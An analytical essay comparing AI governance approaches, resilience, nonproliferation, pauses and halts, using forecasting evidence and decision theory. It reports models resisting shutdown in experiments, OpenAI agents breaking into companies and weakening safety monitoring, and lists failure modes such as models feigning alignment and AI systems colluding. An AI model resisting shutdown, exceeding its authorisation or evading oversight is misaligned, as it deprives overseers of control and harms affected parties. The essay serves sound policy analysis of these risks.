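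The argument from slow adoption has a bigger gap. It applies well to hospitals and factories, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. Much of the danger described in *AI 2040* and the pacing proposals comes from this internal use, before any customer has the model.

### What they support and what they reject

Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach **resilience**, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They contrast it with **nonproliferation**, which limits how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. The table shows how they expect each group of policies to work in the two futures.

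| Policies | Examples | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret measures | Risk research, transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection, early warning systems, support for a free press | Help | Help |
| Wider access | Open release of models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Help | May make control harder |
| Nonproliferation | Licences to build or distribute models, bans on models anyone can download, limits on modifying them | Harm | May help |

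"AI as Normal Technology" recommends the no-regret measures without reservation and wider access cautiously. It rejects nonproliferation, with limited exceptions. Compromise between wider access and nonproliferation is difficult because each makes one of the two futures more dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Thompson had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. By this standard, they call export controls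 on chips modest. They object much more to a system in which the government decides which models companies may release.

Their alternatives for defending against cyberattacks include AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report flaws. To defend against biological attacks, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials. Trusted experts could also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps in these defences. Most of these measures would be useful even if no attacker ever used AI.

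### How restriction could raise the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would make society depend on a few companies and on restrictions that are bound to weaken. If thousands of products used the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside those companies would have the access needed for serious safety work. A government that relied on the restrictions might also neglect other defences, and then a leaked model or a cheaper training method could expose everyone at once.

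Kapoor and Narayanan expect the barrier to AI's spread to weaken because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent for AI, and say that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to keep control would therefore have to restrict more and more. They recall that the US once tried to limit the spread of encryption and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

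MIRI would reply that advanced chips are the physical bottleneck for now. But its draft treaty also restricts research, which Kapoor and Narayanan would take as confirmation that the restrictions keep growing.

The argument about single points of failure is also stronger against some restrictions than others. It applies directly to a national project or a licensing system that leaves a few companies in charge of the best models. A halt would not give anyone a monopoly on a more powerful model, because nobody would be allowed to build one. But it would still give inspectors great power, and it could collapse suddenly, as Davidson warns the slowdown in *AI 2040* could.

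Resilience has a similar weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Defenders still do, so if a hospital takes three years to approve and install an AI security tool, slow adoption gives it little protection and leaves it exposed for longer. MIRI expects defences to fail often against AI-assisted attacks, so it doesn't consider them a substitute for a halt.

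### Three ways to arrive at a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised the probability estimates used to support restrictive policies. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

An **inductive** estimate relies on similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, but no past event closely resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people could control such a system.

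A **deductive** estimate comes from a reliable theory. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often much larger ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress or of how governments will respond to it.

A **subjective** estimate is a forecaster's own judgement. People might still trust it if the forecaster had a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that an ordinary record reveals almost nothing about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. Write this minimum as $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The two differ on only about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of events, and on those events their average scores differ by roughly $\varepsilon$ under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score. Across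 all events, the difference is therefore around $\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0001. Random variation in the average score after $N$ forecasts is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, so to detect the difference we need

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \varepsilon^2$$

That takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record.

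They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study its risks, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. The point about scoring is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. They deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a fair rule for passing laws, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk.

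### Does refusing a number avoid one?

Molly Hickman, of the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities remain useful for policy alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. They also let people check who has been right about AI progress. Such checks address the complaint about accountability better for forecasts of the next few years than for forecasts of extinction.

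A stronger reply is that a government has to act as if the risk were above or below some level, whether or not it names one. Suppose a policy removes a share $f$ of an extinction risk $p$ and has costs $c$, expressed in the same unit as the risk. The policy is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{c}{f}$$

If a licensing system removes a tenth of the extinction risk, and its downsides are as bad as a 0.1 percentage point increase in that risk, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%. A government that rejects the system because of its downsides is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it never states an estimate.

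Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions often increase the risk. When they do, $f$ is negative and no value of $p$ could justify the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that governments should decide by weighing costs and benefits alone. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The first answer is vulnerable because it is also a forecast. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay asked how they can be confident that restricting AI would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their reasons about monopolies and neglected defences are plausible, but they have no past cases of restricting superintelligence from which to measure the effect. The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on such a forecast, but inaction also exposes people to a danger on the basis of a belief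 many of them reject, namely that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need the principle that it is worse for a state to restrict people wrongly than to leave them unprotected.

Another commenter pointed out that any estimate of AI risk assumes some amount of safety work, and forecasters often don't specify how much. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but AI exists only because people build it, and making it do what users want is part of making it sell. Because of this default-path problem, two forecasters who both give a 10% risk may disagree about how much a policy would help.

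### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

In a tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion could narrow the differences between the estimates. AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) spent months trying to change each other's minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

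The institute then tried a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe bringing together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

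Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected that learning whether one of the most informative of these events had happened would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20. So missing information about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The groups had different ideas about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

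The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question was broader than the one about 2100 because it included very low wellbeing and large falls in population. The answers still suggest that many of the sceptics had more doubt about how soon the danger would come than about whether it existed.

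Later results have exposed errors on both sides. In a 2025 review of the original tournament, the institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, but that doesn't mean they are right about extinction.

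The gap between the two groups' risk estimates is large enough to change which policies they should support. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk would lower it by 2 percentage points on the concerned group's median estimate, but by only 0.012 points on the sceptics'. If the measure's downsides were as bad as a 0.1-point increase in risk, the concerned group should support it and the sceptics should oppose it.

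### What happened to their premises in 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because they thought people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie in a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. People had been far ahead in early 2025. A tie is compatible with the prediction, since both may have reached the limit, but the prediction will have failed if AI teams pull clearly ahead in 2027.

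The evidence on cybersecurity is mixed. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than twice as many software flaws as in all of 2025, largely because of AI, according to Clubic. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, roughly the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled. Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws, was important but insufficient. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had publicly listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people responsible for the software. AI has helped defenders find flaws much faster than they can fix them, which supports the call for more investment in resilience and weakens confidence that defenders will win without it.

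The behaviour of OpenAI's agents also challenges the claim that AI gets power only after earning trust. In July they broke into other companies without anyone's authorisation. ABC News reported that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that language about superintelligent entities escaping oversight distorts people's understanding and misdirects their concern. That may be so, but these agents got past the controls without being superintelligent. However, people noticed, the damage was limited, and OpenAI strengthened its containment, which is roughly what resilience is meant to achieve. This outcome offers little reassurance about a much more capable system.

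Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if present trends continue, though he adds that they might not. Narayanan no longer dismisses this possibility as remote. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk, he defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. Four months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will test for such a discontinuity. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and his colleagues think AI is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones.

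Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes mistake what the disagreement is about. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) reduces it to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and sees no reason why it wouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree and still deny that capable AI must become powerful. Their case would be weaker if AI gained power faster than institutions could limit it. A company that automated its own research could produce AI like this while most of the economy was still adopting the previous system.

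### When a weak argument leads to costly safety

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes a related complaint about safety research. People who doubt the risk often say that someone could simply switch a dangerous AI off. The usual answer is that an AI with almost any goal would resist, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. Such an AI would also learn from an urgent shutdown request that it was about to do serious harm. The argument that it would resist even then needs further assumptions about what the AI cares about.

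The experiments he examines, none of which involved a catastrophe, don't supply them. In one study of thirteen models, the three most capable, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, avoided a shutdown 88–95% of the time when it would interrupt their work. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but stayed at 72% for xAI's Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

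Thorstad worries that fear of AIs resisting shutdown has led researchers to accept a high **safety tax**, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. One method trains an AI to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so that it has no reason to delay its own shutdown. Suppose an AI can collect one coin in a short game or press a button to extend the game and collect two. An ordinary AI always extends the game and collects two coins, while the trained AI extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offers 100 coins, the trained AI averages 50.5 instead of 100, because it is indifferent to the game's length, though its users may care about it a great deal.

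This is a good reason to check how large a danger is before making sacrifices to prevent it. It does not show that the danger is small, and Thorstad does not claim that it does. His reply depends mostly on the assumption that the AI would respect people's wishes, which those who expect alignment to fail will deny. His example also concerns one training method in a toy world, and a company could reserve such a method for its most dangerous systems. A global halt would sacrifice far more than a few coins, so his demand for evidence applies even more strongly to it.

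### Policies both camps accept

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people on both sides still support transparency rules, outside audits and legal protection for independent safety researchers. Their list of no-regret policies also includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection, both of which California already requires. Several of the Institute for Progress's recommendations belong in the same category.

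The formula above helps to explain the agreement. Suppose a reporting rule removes a hundredth of the extinction risk, and its drawbacks are no worse than a 0.001 percentage point increase in that risk. The rule is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so even the median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration, who put the risk at 0.12%, should accept it. Most sceptics also have other reasons to accept it, since the reports would reveal fraud, discrimination and ordinary accidents. Such rules also let policymakers choose between openness and restriction later, when there may be better evidence.

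The two camps want the evidence for different purposes. Supporters of a conditional pause hope that audits will show when to stop, while Narayanan and Kapoor hope that better information and stronger defences will make stopping unnecessary. They still want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. If an audit found that an AI was doing most of a company's research, the two camps could immediately disagree about how to respond, unless they had settled beforehand what to do in that case.

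Agreement has not produced much action either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan found no concrete federal measures even on the policies that both camps support, and by early December the main bills in Congress were still only proposals. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a political system in which resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with a single order. If they are right, resilience may be less likely to be adopted than its modest demands suggest, and its supporters, like those of a treaty, have to show how much their effort would raise the probability of adoption.

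## Which decision rule to use when the probabilities are disputed

In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned forecasters ended with a median risk estimate of 20% and the sceptical forecasters with one of 0.12%. Governments have to act before such forecasters agree, and averaging the two figures would persuade neither side. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for these choices, some of which require no probabilities.

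### Three rules, two answers

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, and a government must choose a policy before it knows which. Each policy gets a score in each case, from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best outcome anyone could reasonably hope for. The scores already account for each policy's own downsides. A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best score available in the same case.

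| Policy | Score if alignment is easy | Score if hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Regulated slowdown | 90 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Halt | 60 | 55 | 40 | 0 |

**Expected value** weights each score by its probability. If $q$ is the probability that alignment is hard, continuing is worth $100-100q$, the slowdown $90-50q$ and the halt $60-5q$. Continuing is best if $q$ is below 20%, the slowdown if $q$ is between 20% and about 67%, and the halt if $q$ is higher.

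**Maximin** means choosing the policy with the best worst case. The policies' lowest scores are 0, 40 and 55, so under this rule the government should choose the halt.

**Minimax regret** means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The slowdown's largest regret is 15, compared with 55 and 40 for the other two policies, so under this rule the government should choose the slowdown.

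Advisers who use expected value can agree on a policy without agreeing on the exact probabilities. If one thinks hard alignment is 25% likely and another says 60%, both should support the slowdown. But if they say 10% and 80%, the rule gives them opposite answers. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on how people divide them up. If there are two cases, hard or not hard, hard alignment is 50% likely and the slowdown has the higher expected value. If "hard" is split into three kinds of difficulty, there are four cases, hard alignment becomes 75% likely, and the halt has the higher expected value.

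Maximin ranks policies only by their worst outcomes, so it would rank the halt first even if the chance that alignment is hard were one in a million, or if the slowdown scored 54 in that case instead of 40.

A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone adds a perfectly enforced ban on all advanced chips, which scores 20 if alignment is easy and 90 if it is hard. The largest regret is now 50 for the slowdown, 40 for the halt and 80 for the ban, so a government following this rule should switch from the slowdown to the halt. If the ban is impossible in practice, it should not be included in the comparison.

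The halt in the table always lasts. Suppose instead that an attempted halt might collapse immediately into continuing. If alignment is hard, the attempt scores 55 times the chance that the halt holds, which falls below the slowdown's 40 when the chance of collapse exceeds about 27%. Maximin then favours the slowdown too. When the chance of collapse is between 27% and 75%, the slowdown scores higher whether alignment is hard or not, so none of the three rules favours attempting a halt. Even when the chance of collapse is 25%, expected value favours the attempt only if hard alignment is more than 94% likely.

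In this calculation, the chance of collapse is known and the difficulty of alignment is unknown. If both are unknown, the worst case for an attempted halt is a collapse followed by hard alignment, which scores 0. The slowdown has a better worst case only if it cannot also collapse. If it can, the worst case is 0 for every policy, and maximin cannot rank them.

### When precaution is reasonable

Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks when regulators in this position should use maximin. He starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out:

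- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the people choosing care little about what they could gain above the level that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that people can hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, under option A you get either \$100 or shot, and under option B you get either \$50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that being shot was extremely unlikely might choose A, but someone who knew nothing about the odds would be foolish to take that risk for an extra \$50.

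A halt on AI clearly meets the third condition and arguably the first, but not the second. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. People nearly always give something up when they take precautions against real dangers, so the second condition is rarely met in full, but he doubts that regulators should drop that condition. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people give up to avoid it. If a new technology might bring \$2 billion a year in net benefits or lose \$10 million, a regulator following maximin would have to ban it, but a sensible regulator could accept the possible loss.

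These questions have different answers for the two steps in the invented table. Moving from continuing to a slowdown loses 10 points if alignment is easy and gains 40 if it is hard. Moving from the slowdown to a halt loses another 30 if alignment is easy and gains only 15 more if it is hard. The precautionary argument is therefore much stronger for the first step, although maximin supports both. Someone who thinks a slowdown would hardly help if alignment is hard would give it a score below 40 in that case, which would make the second step look better.

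Precaution also has to cover the dangers of the policy itself. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that trying to guard against every risk forbids every step, "including no step at all". If a halt could lead to permanent tyranny, as Belrose fears, that outcome is one of the halt's worst cases.

Gardiner limits the principle to realistic threats, and Hopster, who defends a version of it for climate policy, reports that scholars on all sides accept some such limit. But people need at least a rough idea of a threat's probability to decide whether it is realistic, so the dispute about probabilities becomes a dispute about which threats to count. MIRI would count both extinction and tyranny, while a sceptic might count only tyranny.

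Others deny that regulators ever lack probabilities in the relevant sense. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) starts from the earlier point that any decision implies a probability. He concludes that agencies should compare costs and benefits as usual, and add a careful argument in words when the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, which doesn't show that the dogs know the odds.

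Both points are sound. A government that chooses the slowdown in the table is acting as if the probability that alignment is hard were between 20% and 67%, but it may have no evidence to justify a figure in that range. It can still consider the easier question of whether a figure outside that range is plausible.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who decide pessimistically because they cannot assign probabilities from people who give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they can. Better forecasts might persuade the first group to accept a gamble that the second group could still refuse.

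### Policies that can change course

**Robust decision making** grew out of RAND's work on military planning and is now common in climate and water policy. It aims to improve decisions rather than predictions, according to Lempert (2025) in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Analysts use a computer model to test a few proposed policies against thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a policy fails, revise it, and test it again. The method covers many futures in less detail than AI 2040's scenario scrutiny, which follows only one.

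The invented table can illustrate this method on a small scale. Suppose a government wants a score of at least 35 whether alignment is easy or hard. Continuing fails if alignment is hard. The slowdown passes if regulators achieve at least seven eighths of what the table assumes, and the halt passes if its chance of collapse is no more than about 36%. The government now knows to investigate how much regulators could achieve and how likely a halt is to collapse. Somebody still has to use judgement to choose the minimum score. If it were 50, the slowdown would fail, and the halt would pass only if its chance of collapse was no more than 9%.

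Analysts also need to test policies against a wide range of futures. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios, each with two endings. They vary in how fast AI improves and in whether one developer or many control it. This variety is a useful start because a policy written for a few American companies could fail if powerful models spread widely. But ten endings cover only a few of the combinations a computer could test.

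The policies that do best in such tests often include a plan for changing course. Suppose the government begins with a slowdown and switches to a halt if tests show that alignment is hard. If the tests are reliable and the delay loses 5 points, this plan scores 90 when alignment is easy and 50 when it is hard. It has the highest expected value whenever hard alignment is between 17% and 86% likely, a wider range than the 20–67% for the slowdown alone. If the tests fail to detect hard alignment half the time, the upper limit falls to 75%. People who disagree widely about the risk could support the same plan, but only if a halt is still possible later, which would require inspectors and chip registers to be in place before the test results arrived.

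### Comparing one side's ideal with the other side's reality

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised Kenneth Arrow for arguing that private companies invest too little in invention and that governments should therefore pay for it. Arrow had examined the market's faults closely but had hardly examined the government's. Demsetz called this common mistake in policy arguments the "nirvana approach", because it compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one. He wanted economists to compare arrangements that could exist. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and then gives the prize to the second without watching.

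People compare AI policies unfairly in two ways. They may reject a policy because it is imperfect, for example because inspectors would miss some hidden chips. This matters only if another policy would reduce the amount of dangerous work that goes undetected. They may also assume that everyone will faithfully carry out the policy they prefer, while the rival policy will face cheating and incompetence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did this when they compared a moratorium without inspectors with a system of deterrence that states work hard to maintain.

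The second form can reverse a ranking. Suppose alignment is hard, and both the slowdown and the halt have a 40% chance of collapsing into continuing. Using the scores from the table:

| Comparison | Slowdown | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can collapse | 40 | 55 |
| Only the halt can collapse | 40 | 33 |
| Only the slowdown can collapse | 24 | 55 |
| Both can collapse | 24 | 33 |

The halt is better when the assumptions about both policies are equally optimistic or equally realistic. A supporter of the slowdown who worries only that the halt might collapse will conclude that the slowdown is better. A supporter of the halt who worries only that the slowdown might fail will pick the right policy but overstate its advantage as 31 points instead of 9.

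The 27% threshold above is also based on the assumption that only the halt could collapse. If the slowdown has a 20% chance of collapse, the threshold for the halt rises to about 42%.

An analyst can judge every policy with equal realism and still assign them different chances of collapse, but has to give evidence for the difference. A slowdown might last longer because companies still profit from new models, or it might fail sooner because every new model gives governments something else to dispute. Even Demsetz found equal realism hard to achieve. *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013) describes his paper on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow, as a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

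### When half a step is worse than none

When the ideal policy is out of reach, the available policy closest to it may not be the best choice. This follows from the theory of second best, a theorem that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) introduces the theorem with an example from Amartya Sen, in which someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red.

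The theorem concerns the best combination of several goods when producing more of one leaves less for the others. Let $F$ measure total welfare and $G$ describe the limits on production. A subscript marks the effect of a little more of one good, and good $n$ serves as the point of comparison. At the ideal combination, every other good $i$ satisfies

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n}=\frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

This means that people value the last unit of each good in proportion to its production cost. Suppose something prevents the first good from meeting this condition. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that the best combination still available will generally break the condition for the other goods too, even if they could meet it. A rule that is right in an ideal world may therefore be wrong when another ideal condition is not met.

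The parts of a halt depend on each other in a similar way. Suppose the ideal version stops both chip production and the training of new models for two years. The table gives invented risks of catastrophe for each combination.

| | Factories keep making AI chips | Factories stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 50% | 40% |
| Training stops for two years | 55% | 20% |

Stopping training lowers the risk by 20 points if the chip factories stop as well, but raises it by 5 points if they don't, because developers then resume with a huge stock of unused chips. A government that cannot close the factories might do better with limits on training that continue after two years.

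*The Epistemology of Second Best* concludes from the theorem only that we can't tell whether a partial step will help or harm without examining it, not that such steps usually do harm. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the result depends on goods whose values interact. When each good adds the same value regardless of the others, it still makes sense to get as close to the ideal as possible. Legal protection for whistleblowers is probably a measure of this kind, since it helps with or without a treaty. Restrictions on one country or one stage of development need more scrutiny because their effect depends on what everyone else is doing.

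### Measures that fail together

If nobody knows which measure will work, using several seems safer than relying on one. How much safer depends on whether they fail in the same circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, any one of which can prevent disaster if it works. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

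The truth is probably in between, but even a small shared weakness makes a large difference. If there is a 1% chance that some condition defeats all ten techniques, the total risk can't fall below 1%, however many more techniques developers add. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure would be about as good as all ten together.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

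- developers are unwilling to accept the costs of safety;
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
- models learn early to pretend that they are aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in general;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- models apply their alignment training in dangerous ways in new situations.

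| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | 5 | 0 |
| Training on AI ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate between AIs before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Changing a model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Building up abilities from tasks that humans have divided into parts | 2 | 0 |

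The first three techniques fit easily into companies' current methods, but they share five weaknesses, so using all three adds much less protection than one might expect from three techniques. Debate and changes to internal representations complement each other better, because only one condition, dangerous behaviour in new situations, defeats both. That condition threatens every technique on the list except Scientist AI, which companies may refuse to adopt because it would probably be less capable.

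A condition counts whenever it creates more than a negligible chance of failure, so the numbers are not risk estimates. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is not fully consistent. They list the last technique as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The main point still holds, since techniques that rely on similar training and similar judges are likely to have similar faults.

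The same reasoning applies to policies. A war between the US and China could end a treaty, remove inspectors from data centres and lead both governments to suspend domestic rules. A sudden jump in AI capability could outpace regulators, safety researchers and cyber defences at once. But better algorithms weaken controls on chips and need not weaken alignment research.

A less reliable measure can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons than the measures already in place. Suppose a country's existing rules have a 30% chance of failing to prevent disaster. Adding a second measure that also has a 30% chance of failure, and fails whenever the rules do, leaves the risk at 30%. Adding one that fails 60% of the time, for unrelated reasons, cuts the risk to 18%.

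### Tests for a comparison

A comparison of policies should pass six tests:

- It measures every policy against the same default path, which includes what governments and companies would probably do anyway.
- It applies the same degree of realism to every policy. If one can be badly run, evaded or abandoned, so can the others, unless there is evidence of a difference.
- It keeps the chance of adoption apart from the effect of adoption. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 experts doubted both the feasibility and the desirability of most of the measures they assessed. An undesirable measure deserves no support, but an infeasible one may become feasible with more effort.
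- It considers how policies interact, including whether one works without the others and whether they would fail together.
- It reports how far each disputed number would have to move to change the ranking, and whether another decision rule would change it.
- It asks which mistakes people could correct. A company can restart a paused training run, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a misaligned superintelligence might leave no one able to try again. A pause that can end is easier to correct than either, provided that someone has the power and the incentive to end it.
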